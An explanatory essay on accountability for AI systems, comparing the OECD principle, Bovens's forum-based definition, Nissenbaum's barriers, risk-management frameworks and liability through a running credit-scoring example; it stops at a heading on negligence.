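# Accountability for the proper functioning of AI systems: what developers, operators and users owe

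## What it means to be accountable for an AI system

The people and organisations behind an AI system are accountable for it when they must explain and justify their conduct to someone who can question them, judge their answers and impose consequences. The idea comes from government, where parliaments, courts and auditors hold officials to account. Policymakers now apply it to the companies that build AI systems, the organisations that deploy them and the individuals who work with them. Hardly anyone objects to the idea itself, but people disagree about what it requires of each group.

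The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that issues policy standards, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and revised it in 2023 and 2024. Under Principle 1.5, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the OECD's four other principles, which concern beneficial growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, and safety. "AI actors" are those who play an active part in a system's life, from planning and data collection through to retirement. The Recommendation has no legal force, and governments that adhere to it make only a political commitment. However, the OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in their rules or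 guidance.

What an actor owes depends on its role and on the context, so a company that trains a model and a clinic that buys it owe different things. It also depends on the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as knowledge grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, onto the internet when worms were still new. It spread much faster than he had expected, and he lost control of it. At the time, it was fair to ask whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept surprise as an excuse today.

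The OECD is less clear about users. Its definition of AI actors includes individuals who "deploy or operate AI", which seems to cover an employee who runs a system at work. Yet Principle 1.5 mentions "AI system users" separately, among those AI actors should co-operate with.

*Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the OECD's commentary on the principle, explains why the OECD chose the word "accountability" over "responsibility" and "liability". Responsibility can imply moral expectations, or only a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability concerns the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do, typically a duty to bear the cost of a harm or to pay a penalty. Accountability, as the OECD uses the term, is the expectation that organisations and individuals will ensure that their systems function properly throughout the lifecycle and demonstrate that they do, for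 example by documenting key decisions or by allowing audits "where justified". After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one in future.

### What counts as proper functioning

The OECD Recommendation does not define "proper functioning". The closest it comes is the safety principle, under which systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. One could therefore apply at least four tests: whether the system meets its specification, serves its intended purpose, complies with the law, and respects wider principles such as fairness and transparency. A system can pass some of these tests and fail others.

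Suppose a vendor builds a credit-scoring system and sells it to a bank, which runs it on 10,000 loan applications a month. A loan officer sees each score and signs off the decision. Every month the bank wrongly refuses 200 applicants (2 per cent), who lose €500 each, perhaps because they have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms. Their losses total €100,000 a month.

Suppose the contract between vendor and bank allows wrongful refusals of up to 3 per cent. The system then meets its specification every month, but 200 people are still €500 poorer. A system that meets its specification can also do much greater harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer assigned to write software that moved an X-ray device up or down a pole to whatever height a technician had set. The software did this correctly, but one day a technician set the device to tabletop height without realising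 that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. The programmer had solved the problem he was assigned without thinking about the room in which the device would operate.

A system can also do well in testing and then fail at its purpose. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies so that it can warn a farmer. If its developers train it on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in town, it may learn to detect snow instead and classify a wolf in a street as a husky. Similarly, if the vendor trained a credit model mostly on salaried people, the model may treat regular monthly pay as the mark of a good borrower and reject self-employed applicants who would have repaid.

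A system can also serve the bank's purpose and still be unlawful. Suppose that 150 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants belong to an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of all applicants. The bank might be content with how well the scores predict default and still breach discrimination law. In a country with weak consumer protection, a bank can lawfully give applicants no way to contest a score. That would fall short of the OECD's transparency principle, under which AI actors should give people the information they need to challenge an output that harms them.

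A workable definition has to combine these tests. A system functions properly if it works as intended, and as law and accepted standards require, for as long as it is in use. This definition does not settle what the standards should be, and Lechterman (2022), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability cannot settle it either. In his view, accountability serves mainly to verify that people comply with standards that have already been set. He thinks a duty to give accounts is still useful before then, because it can expose and discourage gross wrongdoing even where people disagree about norms, and the accounts can help regulators write better rules. But accountability cannot determine whether 2 per cent is an acceptable rate of wrongful refusal, or whether wrongful refusals may fall mainly on one group.

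### Accountability as a relation

The OECD's version calls for actors to keep records so that they can respond "to inquiry", but it does not name anyone who will inquire. A bank could largely satisfy it by filing documents that nobody reads.

Political science has a stricter definition. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court or an audit office. Bovens complained that accountability had become one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against", and that people used it for almost anything they liked about good government. The word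 comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned, and citizens now demand accounts from those in power. Bovens's definition keeps this core meaning of giving an account to someone.

The possibility of consequences matters in this definition even when none follow, because it distinguishes answering to someone from volunteering information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish anybody. An ombudsman, for example, often lacks that power but still gets people redress. By the same reasoning, he rejects transparency as a synonym for accountability. If the vendor publishes its model's error rates on a website, a forum can use them, but nobody in particular has to read them and nobody can make the vendor answer for them. Bovens's definition also differs from the OECD's on timing.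 He places accountability after the fact, though he allows that actors who expect to answer later will behave differently beforehand, while the OECD's definition is mostly about what actors do in advance.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), apply Bovens's definition of accountability to AI and name three necessary conditions for it. The parties must recognise the forum's authority, because otherwise reporting is voluntary. The forum must be able to interrogate the actor, since someone who answers only to their own conscience is not accountable. This scrutiny must also limit the actor's power, so that the actor cannot carry out a delegated task however they please.

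Accountability also differs from moral responsibility because it requires an outside questioner. Under strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was careless, a company may have to answer for a harm even if it is not morally to blame. A person can also be morally to blame and have nobody to answer to.

The loan case fits these conditions imperfectly. Novelli and colleagues trace authority to delegation, as when citizens give an official a task and the official answers to them for it. The bank delegated the scoring to the vendor, so the vendor owes the bank an account. But the applicant delegated nothing, so any obligation the bank has to give her an account must come from elsewhere, mainly from law. Where no law requires an account, she may not get a meaningful one. Novelli and colleagues note that the party who delegates and the party who demands the account can differ, but they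 set the difference aside for simplicity. It matters a good deal for people affected by an AI system they didn't choose.

They also break the relation down into seven features, each answering a question. Their example is a bank customer who asks for an explanation of a creditworthiness algorithm and may get the decision revised. The table below lists the features for this case, in three columns because the case contains at least three such relations.

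| Feature | Bank to applicant | Vendor to bank | Loan officer to bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context (what for?) | Consumer lending with automated scores | Supply and upkeep of the scoring system | Daily handling of applications |
| Range (about what?) | The refusal and the scoring behind it | Training data, testing, error rate | Whether he checked the score against the file |
| Actor (who?) | The bank | The vendor | The loan officer |
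| Forum (to whom?) | The applicant, with a regulator or court behind her | The bank | His manager |
| Standard (according to what?) | Discrimination and consumer law | The contract and its specification | The bank's lending rules |
| Process (how?) | Request for an explanation, complaint, lawsuit | Audit, contract review | Review of a sample of files |
| Consequences (what follows?) | New decision, compensation, fine | Repairs, loss of the contract | Retraining, warning |

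The applicant can be left without an answer even when the second and third of these relations work as they should. The vendor kept to its contract and the loan officer followed the rules, but neither owes her anything directly. The opposite danger is what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same actor by different criteria, as when a regulator cares about discrimination and shareholders care about defaults. Novelli and colleagues warn that badly organised accountability can produce gaps, where nobody answers, or surpluses, where procedures accumulate without making anyone safer.

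### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable when computer systems cause harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits those barriers and examines what changes with machine learning, where developers train a model on data instead of writing its rules by hand.

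Nissenbaum calls the most familiar barrier to accountability "many hands". So many people contribute to a computer system that none of them seems to have caused the harm. A classic case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

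Machine learning involves even more people. Somebody has to turn "creditworthy" into something a model can predict, such as no missed payment in two years. Others pick the data, choose a type of model, tune it, decide that it is good enough and monitor it in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, which also took many people to build. A bias can enter with the data and grow at later stages. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem rather than a limit on what anyone could know.

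A forum does not always have to find the guilty individual. Bovens lists four ways to deal with the problem of many hands: a forum can hold the organisation itself to account, hold the person at the top to account, make every member answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate. It is also hard work, and courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the organisation to account instead.

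The next barrier is "bugs", Nissenbaum's term for the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. In 1996 this was often just an excuse. Machine learning makes it more plausible, because a trained model works statistically and will get some cases wrong however carefully people build it. Developers distrust a model that scores 100 per cent, since it probably fits its training data too closely and will do badly on new cases. So the vendor can call the 200 wrongful refusals expected error and be right in a sense, but they still resulted from people's choices. Someone decided that an error rate of 2 per cent was good enough for release, and someone set the score below which the bank refuses a loan. Cooper and colleagues add that the line between unavoidable and careless errors moves as tools improve, so programmers have to answer for errors that once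 passed as inevitable.

People also blame the computer itself. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Nissenbaum compared the computer to the bullet in a shooting, which is part of the cause but has no intentions.

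Machine learning gives developers more convincing ways to excuse a system's errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that its engineers show to be 94 per cent accurate and that performs at that rate in use. The engineers can answer any complaint by saying that the model performs as promised. That is true of the model as a whole but doesn't help a patient whose tumour it missed. Developers can also blame chance. Merely changing the order of the training examples can alter how well a tumour-detection model performs, so they can attribute a missed tumour to randomness rather than to their decision to release that particular version. If a patient won't accept that the error was within the expected rate, developers may instead call it a bug.

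The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2004 proposal by Floridi and Sanders that sufficiently autonomous software can be morally accountable, though not responsible, much as a dog can. If the software behaved badly, people would modify or delete it. Johnson objects that this turns attention away from the people who built and deployed the system, and leaves open who should make amends. The objection seems right in the loan case, because deleting the scoring model would not give the people it had refused an explanation or their €500.

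The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while using licence terms to disclaim any responsibility for how well the products work. Cooper and colleagues find that this practice has continued in machine learning, where vendors also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors away from their systems, and manufacturers shift blame to the person using the product. They give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. The credit-scoring vendor could disclaim responsibility for the scores in its contract, refuse to show the bank its training data, and maintain that the loan officer should have used his own judgement.

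Nissenbaum and her co-authors would address part of this problem with strict liability for harms to which many people contribute. But she distinguishes liability from accountability. In a liability case, a court looks for a party to compensate the victim, and once it has found one, the others can avoid answering for the harm. Accountability applies to everyone who had a part in the outcome.

Cooper and colleagues argue from examples, which show how these excuses work but not how often people get away with them. They also give a counterexample. When critics found bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company pointed out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. Computer scientists mostly didn't dismiss discrimination as a bug or a fact about the mathematics, and researchers came to expect developers to look for unfairness and correct it.

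### Four views of what accountability requires

Novelli and colleagues identify four goals that policymakers pursue through accountability, which are compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. They observe that policymakers tend to stress some of these at the expense of others. The wider debate shows much the same tendency, and four views recur in it. The first is that the vendor and the bank meet their obligation chiefly by managing risk in advance and on an ongoing basis, as a further clause of the OECD principle also requires. The second is that accountability means liability, so somebody has to pay for the €100,000 that applicants lose each month. The third is that a human must be in charge, in this case a loan officer who can understand the score and overrule it. The fourth is that explanation comes first, so the bank must be able to tell the applicant why it refused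 her and must have kept the records someone else would need to check that answer.

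## The view that accountability means managing risk in advance

In risk management, an organisation repeatedly looks for the harms it might cause, estimates how likely and how severe they are, reduces them, and checks whether that worked. If accountability mainly requires this, the vendor and the bank fulfil most of their duty before any applicant hears that the bank has refused her.

Managing risk in advance can prevent harm that compensation cannot undo. A court might award a refused applicant her €500 two years later, but it cannot get back the flat she lost to another buyer, and no award would have helped the patient under the X-ray device. If the vendor had checked before the sale how its model treats people without a regular salary, the applicant might not have suffered a loss.

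Risk management also avoids much of the problem of many hands, because before an accident each organisation only needs a task it can perform with the knowledge it has. The vendor can use its training data to measure how often its model errs for different groups, and the bank knows its own applicants well enough to check whether they resemble the people in that data.

The OECD assigns tasks this way in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026. The guidance covers suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital; companies that develop and run AI systems; and companies that use AI in their business. It calls this last group "users", which includes banks. Under the guidance, a bank should list its uses of AI, ask its vendors which risks they found and what they did about them, and run its own tests where it can.

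The process also leaves records that someone else can check. A bank that follows it has a dated entry showing who estimated 200 wrongful refusals a month, what data they used, and who accepted the figure. If the true number is 600, a regulator can ask whether the estimate was careless or circumstances changed. Having recorded an expected error rate also makes it hard for a company to claim that nobody was responsible for the errors.

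### How risk management entered the OECD principle

In the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, the accountability principle consisted only of the sentence about proper functioning. Risk management and traceability came under the neighbouring principle of robustness, security and safety. Traceability means keeping records of data, design decisions and operation so that someone can reconstruct an outcome. The OECD left both concepts there when it revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, but moved them to the accountability principle, Principle 1.5, in May 2024 because it had decided that this was "the most appropriate principle for these concepts".

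The traceability clause hardly changed in the move. In both versions, traceability is meant to let people analyse a system's outputs and respond "to inquiry", a purpose that arguably always had more to do with accountability than with robustness. The risk management clause listed privacy, digital security, safety and bias as risks in 2019, and the 2024 version adds human rights in general, labour rights and intellectual property. Actors should now also "adopt responsible business conduct" and, where appropriate, co-operate with their suppliers, users and other stakeholders.

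Under the 2019 text, accountability concerned results, and how a company achieved them was an engineering question. Since 2024, a bank that keeps no records and never assesses its risks has failed on accountability even if its system has not yet harmed anyone. The principle now also covers earlier stages of a system's development, so the vendor of a credit model should address the mistreatment of the workers who labelled its data, even if the model works perfectly.

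The revision made the OECD's existing interpretation official. The OECD's 2023 report *Advancing accountability in AI* concludes that actors need to govern and manage risks throughout a system's life to fulfil their duty to be accountable for its proper functioning. The danger is that a company treats risk management as the whole duty. But the original sentence remains as the first paragraph of the principle, so a bank with exemplary risk management and a malfunctioning system has met only part of its duty.

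### The process step by step

The risk management process is older than modern machine learning. *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, is a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that any organisation can apply to any kind of risk. ISO notes that it cannot be used for certification. The newer ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI across a whole organisation, and auditors can certify companies against it.

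*AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, a company sets policies and roles, works out the context and the risks, assesses those risks, and acts on them. NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist, and they need not be done in order. In the full framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, which NIST is revising, governing is part of all of an organisation's risk management, while the other functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

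Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring systems, to follow a version of the process. The OECD's guidance is voluntary and has six steps. The table compares these frameworks, largely following the OECD's mapping. The OECD offers that mapping as a guide to related provisions, not as proof that they are equivalent.

| OECD due diligence step | ISO 31000 | NIST function | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
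| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Leadership, integration, design | Govern | Leadership, planning, support | Risk and quality management systems |
| 2. Identify and assess harms | Context, identification, analysis, evaluation | Govern, map | Risk and impact assessment | Known and foreseeable risks |
| 3. Stop, prevent and mitigate harms | Risk treatment | Map, manage | Risk treatment | Risk management measures |
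| 4. Track results | Monitoring and review | Measure | Performance evaluation, improvement | Testing, monitoring after sale |
| 5. Communicate | Recording and reporting | Manage | Communication | Information for deployers |
| 6. Provide or co-operate in remedy | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

**Context.** An organisation first decides which system and use it is assessing, whose interests count, and what criteria it will apply. This step matters because ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. A bank that cares only about profit loses a little interest income when it refuses a good borrower, but may lose the whole loan when it accepts a bad one. It would count the applicants' €100,000 a month only as a risk of lawsuits or bad press. The AI Act prevents such a narrow assessment by specifying risks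 to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the OECD's guidance does so by concentrating on harm to people, society and the environment.

**Identification.** The next task is to list what could go wrong. The Act's risk management rule, set out with the 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the vendor to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended. The vendor must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using a score built for small consumer loans to decide on mortgages. The OECD suggests checking incident databases, court cases and complaints, and talking to people the system may affect. For example, a self-employed applicant could probably have alerted the vendor to the problem of irregular income before any test revealed it.

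**Analysis.** For each risk, the organisation estimates likelihood and severity. The OECD divides severity into three parts:

- Scale is how grave the harm is. A wrongful refusal that costs €500 is much less grave than a wrong prison sentence.
- Scope is how far it reaches, for example how many people it affects. Here that is 200 people a month.
- Irremediability is how hard it is to put people back where they were. The bank can refund money and reconsider an application, but it cannot undo the collapse of a business that needed the loan in March.

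Likelihood is hard to establish because the bank sees only some of its mistakes. It finds out that it wrongly accepted someone when the borrower stops paying, but it never learns that someone it refused would have repaid. To estimate the 200, it would have to run a test, such as lending to a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and seeing how many repay. ISO's definition of likelihood also allows subjective and purely verbal estimates, so an entry in a risk register (the organisation's list of risks) may be a measurement or a guess, and an outside reader needs to know which.

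**Evaluation.** The organisation compares its estimates with the criteria it chose at the start and decides what to deal with first. The OECD expects companies to have a credible way of setting priorities and to make progress against targets with deadlines, but not to resolve everything at once.

Under Article 9, the vendor should first eliminate or reduce a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training to the operator. For the self-employed applicants, the vendor could retrain the model on better data, route their applications to a different scoring method, or warn the bank that the model is unreliable for them. The warning takes the vendor the least effort and leaves most of the work to the bank, so it makes sense that the law does not let the vendor start with it.

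The vendor must also set measures and probability thresholds, then test the system against them before selling it. If it could choose the threshold after testing, it would probably pick one the model already met, such as a limit of 3 per cent for a model with 2.8 per cent wrongful refusals.

Monitoring is needed because systems and their surroundings change. If a recession pushed wrongful refusals from 2 to 2.6 per cent, applicants would lose €130,000 a month instead of €100,000, and the vendor would still be meeting its contract. Article 9 therefore requires the vendor to evaluate further risks using data it collects after the sale, and to keep reviewing the whole risk management process for as long as the system is in use.

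The OECD guidance goes further than the other frameworks by including remedy. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should try to restore people to the position they would otherwise have been in, for example through a new decision, compensation or an apology. The OECD presents remedy and consultation of affected people as filling gaps in other frameworks, and its own mapping supports this, since it lists no provision on remedy from ISO, NIST or the AI Act. Those frameworks' processes might lead the bank to improve its model for people who apply in June, but they would not provide a remedy for an applicant it wrongly refused in March.

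### When the AI Act's duties begin

The vendor does not yet have to comply with Article 9. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

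The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Companies that follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

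Older systems get a further exemption. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its operators (a term that includes both providers and deployers) only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank could keep using a scoring system from 2026 for years without its vendor ever having to carry out an Article 9 process. The exemption could even discourage repairs, because a vendor that retrained the model on self-employed applicants would take on the full set of duties if the retraining counted as a significant design change.

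### Who does the work inside a company

A manager whose bonus depends on lending volume is a poor judge of whether the lending system is safe. Many companies, especially banks, therefore separate three roles in an arrangement called the three lines of defence.

Risk owners run the activity that creates the risk and must control it. In the bank, this would be the head of consumer lending. Risk controllers, usually in a risk or compliance department, set the method and challenge the owners' estimates. They might ask how the head of lending arrived at 200 wrongful refusals when the bank never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. Internal auditors examine whether owners and controllers did their jobs, and report to the board. An auditor might look up how often the controllers objected to a launch in the past three years and what happened next.

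Separating the owners, controllers and auditors makes it harder for one optimistic person to decide the matter. It also gives the board someone to question, which creates some accountability inside the bank. But all three groups work for the bank, not for the applicants.

### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose the bank can buy extra data on irregular incomes for €30,000 a month, and that this halves the wrongful refusals. Expected harm is the number of cases multiplied by the loss in each, so it falls from 200 × €500 = €100,000 to 100 × €500 = €50,000. The safeguard costs less than the €50,000 of harm it prevents, and the remaining €50,000 is the residual risk.

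Suppose also that a second safeguard, at a further €40,000 a month, would halve the refusals again.

| Safeguards | Wrongful refusals a month | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Harm plus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| First | 100 | €50,000 | €30,000 | €80,000 |
| Both | 50 | €25,000 | €70,000 | €95,000 |

Whether €50,000 a month is acceptable depends on the test. Under a cost-benefit test, the company would buy the first safeguard but not the second, which would cost €40,000 to prevent €25,000 of harm. British safety law uses a stricter test, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, a company has to pay for a safeguard unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, so it might have to buy the second one too. If the company had to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, it would have to buy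 both and look for more.

The AI Act does not make clear which of these tests applies. Article 9 includes the phrase "as far as technically feasible", but it also covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or information, and it requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges this or by what measure. While the Act was still a draft, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original approach unworkable and backed amendments that would bring in reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act through the principles of precaution and proportionality and the "reasonably practicable" test. Vendors would then have to do more as potential harms become more severe, which seems sensible. Until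 regulators or courts adopt a reading, however, vendors will have to choose their own.

The totals also don't show who bears the harm. In the original example, 150 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants belonged to an ethnic minority. Suppose the new income data covers mainly the large banks, where fewer minority applicants have accounts, so the safeguard prevents the wrongful refusal of all 50 majority applicants but only 50 of the minority applicants. Expected harm halves as planned, but all 100 applicants still wrongly refused belong to the minority. A bank that looked only at the €50,000 would record a success, even though the discrimination case against it had become stronger. Discrimination law does not let a reduction in total harm offset this disparity, so the bank needs a separate limit on it.

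### Rare catastrophes and capability thresholds

A different risk can have the same expected harm. Suppose attackers have a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of getting into the scoring system, stealing the financial records of 200,000 customers and defrauding each of them of €500. The loss would be €100 million, so the expected harm is again €100,000 a month (0.001 × €100 million).

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes the two risks look the same, but they call for different decisions. The bank can pay for the wrongful refusals every month out of its income. If it set aside the same €100,000 a month for the theft, it would have €12 million after ten years, and a theft would cost more than eight times that. The bank might then go bankrupt and leave its customers without compensation. Yet it has an 89 per cent chance of getting through the ten years without a theft, so a manager who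 spends nothing on security will probably look prudent.

The estimate for wrongful refusals is also more reliable than the estimate for the catastrophe. With some effort, the bank can count wrongful refusals and learn within months whether a safeguard has halved them. It cannot do this for an event that it expects once in 83 years. If the true chance were ten times higher, at 1 per cent a month, the expected harm would be €1 million a month, but the bank would still be more likely than not to go five years without an incident. And if the catastrophe involved deaths instead of money, the bank could not undo the harm with a refund.

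The OECD says that a company facing one unlikely but very severe risk and another that is likely but milder should show that it is considering and monitoring both, and that it can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". Under this guidance, the company should keep the unlikely risk under review, but it can decide which risk to prioritise.

This problem is extreme for the companies that build the most capable AI models, because nobody has records from which to calculate the monthly chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore published frameworks built around capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and the framework specifies the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model can do it.

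To set a threshold, a developer picks a severe harm and works out what currently prevents it. For example, few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, so the threshold might be the ability to give someone with ordinary scientific training the help they lack. The developer then tests for that ability with expert questions, simulated tasks, or trials in which novices attempt parts of the work with and without the model. Tests happen only at intervals, and users may later get more out of a model than the testers did, so a cautious developer acts when the model reaches a warning level somewhat below the threshold.

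When a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply the listed measures, such as better protection against theft of the model, filters on its answers, or restrictions on who may use it. If the measures are not ready, the developer is supposed to delay the release or stop training. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model had "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. High capability required safeguards before release, and Critical capability also required them during development.

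The OECD's guidance suggests that a developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned size could train a smaller one first. The developer could also release a system gradually as evidence about the risks comes in, and set out in writing what would trigger a correction and how binding that plan is.

Capability thresholds are useful because a developer can test what a model is able to do but cannot measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster. They also commit the developer before it has a finished product and a release date to protect. But a threshold still relies on implicit judgements of likelihood and severity, because someone has to decide how much help to a novice is too much and, later, whether the risk that remains after safeguards is tolerable. Tests can also show that a model has an ability more convincingly than that it lacks one, and the scheme works only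 if the company honours it. Thresholds would not help with the wrongful credit refusals either, because a credit model causes harm through ordinary errors, even if it has no dangerous abilities.

### What the process leaves open

In the loan example, the bank decides what is tolerable and the applicants bear the result. The same is true of risk management generally. The OECD tells companies to set their own "risk-tolerance thresholds", and since Article 9 puts the duty on the provider, the vendor will be the first to judge what is acceptable for people it will never meet. The vendor has an interest in that judgment, as does the bank. In the calculation above, the bank pays the €30,000 while the applicants gain the €50,000, so the bank would be better off doing nothing unless the additional good loans earn enough to cover the cost. The OECD argues that responsible companies gain trust and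 find it easier to reach investors, business partners and foreign markets. That may often be true, but the bank would have reason to adopt safeguards that pay for themselves even if no one held it accountable.

Defenders of risk management can reply that somebody has to set a tolerance. The bank could avoid all wrongful refusals only by lending to everyone, including people the debt would ruin. A bank with no stated tolerance still has one in practice, and outsiders can challenge a figure more easily once it is in writing. The OECD also wants companies to consult affected people on priorities and to publish their reasons. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argues for involving stakeholders more and for more guidance from regulators.

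This reply is sound but incomplete. Consultation shares the decision only if it can change the number. If an association of borrowers tells the bank that it can accept at most 50 wrongful refusals a month, and the bank stays at 100, the bank has still decided alone. A regulator with the power to impose the limit of 50 would change that.

Another difficulty is that a register contains only the risks somebody thought of. Article 9 covers risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, and a vendor whose staff all earn monthly salaries may not foresee many of the risks for people with irregular incomes. The usual answer is to repeat the process. ISO stresses that organisations should revise their analysis in light of new experience, and the OECD tells them to look for harms that earlier rounds overlooked. This works reasonably well for frequent, visible and moderate harms. It helps much less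 with the wrongly refused applicants, whom nobody notices unless the bank looks for them, and it comes too late for a catastrophe that nobody records as a risk until it has happened.

There is disagreement about how much help companies should get with their lists. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, is disappointed that the 2026 guidance does not set out the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. It also criticises the guidance for not mentioning the connection with governments that use AI, some of which may use it for repression, and for referring only indirectly to the gaps that other standards leave on consultation and remedy.

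The OECD says it kept the guidance "risk-agnostic" so that it would not go out of date, and it refers companies to the risks that other frameworks describe. This approach has some merit, because companies may treat an official list as complete. But OECD Watch seems to have the stronger argument, at least where companies have an interest in not looking for risks. If the guidance had described how credit models can fail people with irregular incomes, the vendor could not easily have called that failure unforeseeable. The OECD could also have updated a list, as it has updated the Recommendation. OECD Watch still credits the guidance with covering matters that many parallel laws and standards miss and with stressing consultation at every step, and it advises campaigners to use the guidance in complaints.

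The most basic objection is that Bovens's definition requires giving an account to a forum, and an organisation can manage risk without doing so. A bank could carry out every step of ISO 31000 flawlessly, with owners, controllers and auditors all in place, without anyone outside the bank learning of it. However careful the bank was, it would not be accountable to its applicants by this definition.

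Advocates of the risk-based view can accept the definition and argue that their process produces records a forum can examine. Suppose a regulator asks a vendor why its model rejects self-employed people. It may get no useful answer unless it has records that let it ask why the vendor rated that risk as low in May, when the vendor's own tests had shown the problem in April.

Some forums of this kind exist or are coming. The amended AI Act lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documents the Act requires, through market surveillance authorities, when they need them for their work. Once Article 9 applies to the vendor, an equality body could use this power to read the vendor's risk file. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, on which the 2026 guidance builds, have a complaints system run by National Contact Points, offices that each participating government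 sets up. Compliance with the guidelines is voluntary, so a Contact Point cannot impose a penalty.

Risk management therefore becomes accountability when there is a forum to answer to, and how strong that accountability is depends on what the forum can do. An equality body that has the vendor's file can ask hard questions about the 150 minority applicants, and the answers might lead to changes in the model. But neither the file nor a complaint to a Contact Point gives any of those applicants a right to her €500.

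## The view that accountability means paying for harm

An organisation can manage its risks carefully and still leave the people it harms to bear their own losses. Those who equate accountability with liability see this as the main weakness of risk management. In their view, whoever is accountable for a system should pay when it does harm. The applicant would then get her €500, and the bank and the vendor would have a financial reason to refuse fewer people like her.

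### Why the companies should pay

One reason is fairness. The vendor earns fees from the scoring system, and the bank saves the wages of the loan officers it would otherwise need. If applicants bear the €100,000 a month that the system's errors cost, people who never chose it are subsidising the companies that profit from it. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a similar argument, calling liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing" the problem of sharing the risks of modern production fairly.

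Liability also gives companies an incentive that does not depend on what a regulator knows. A regulator that wants to prescribe safeguards for credit scoring must find out which ones exist, what they cost and how well they work. The vendor's engineers already know much of this. If the vendor has to pay for every wrongful refusal, it will look for safeguards itself, and a court only has to establish the harm.

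Nissenbaum (1996) argued in *Accountability in a computerized society* that the software industry's excuse for bugs, that they are inevitable, is a reason to hold producers strictly liable for them. Victims would not have to find a careless person among the many who worked on the system, and producers would have a reason to take extraordinary care. The law already treats some other dangerous things this way. In many places, a tiger's owner has to pay if it hurts someone, even if he took precautions, as Kahn explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026).

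### Negligence and the Hand formula

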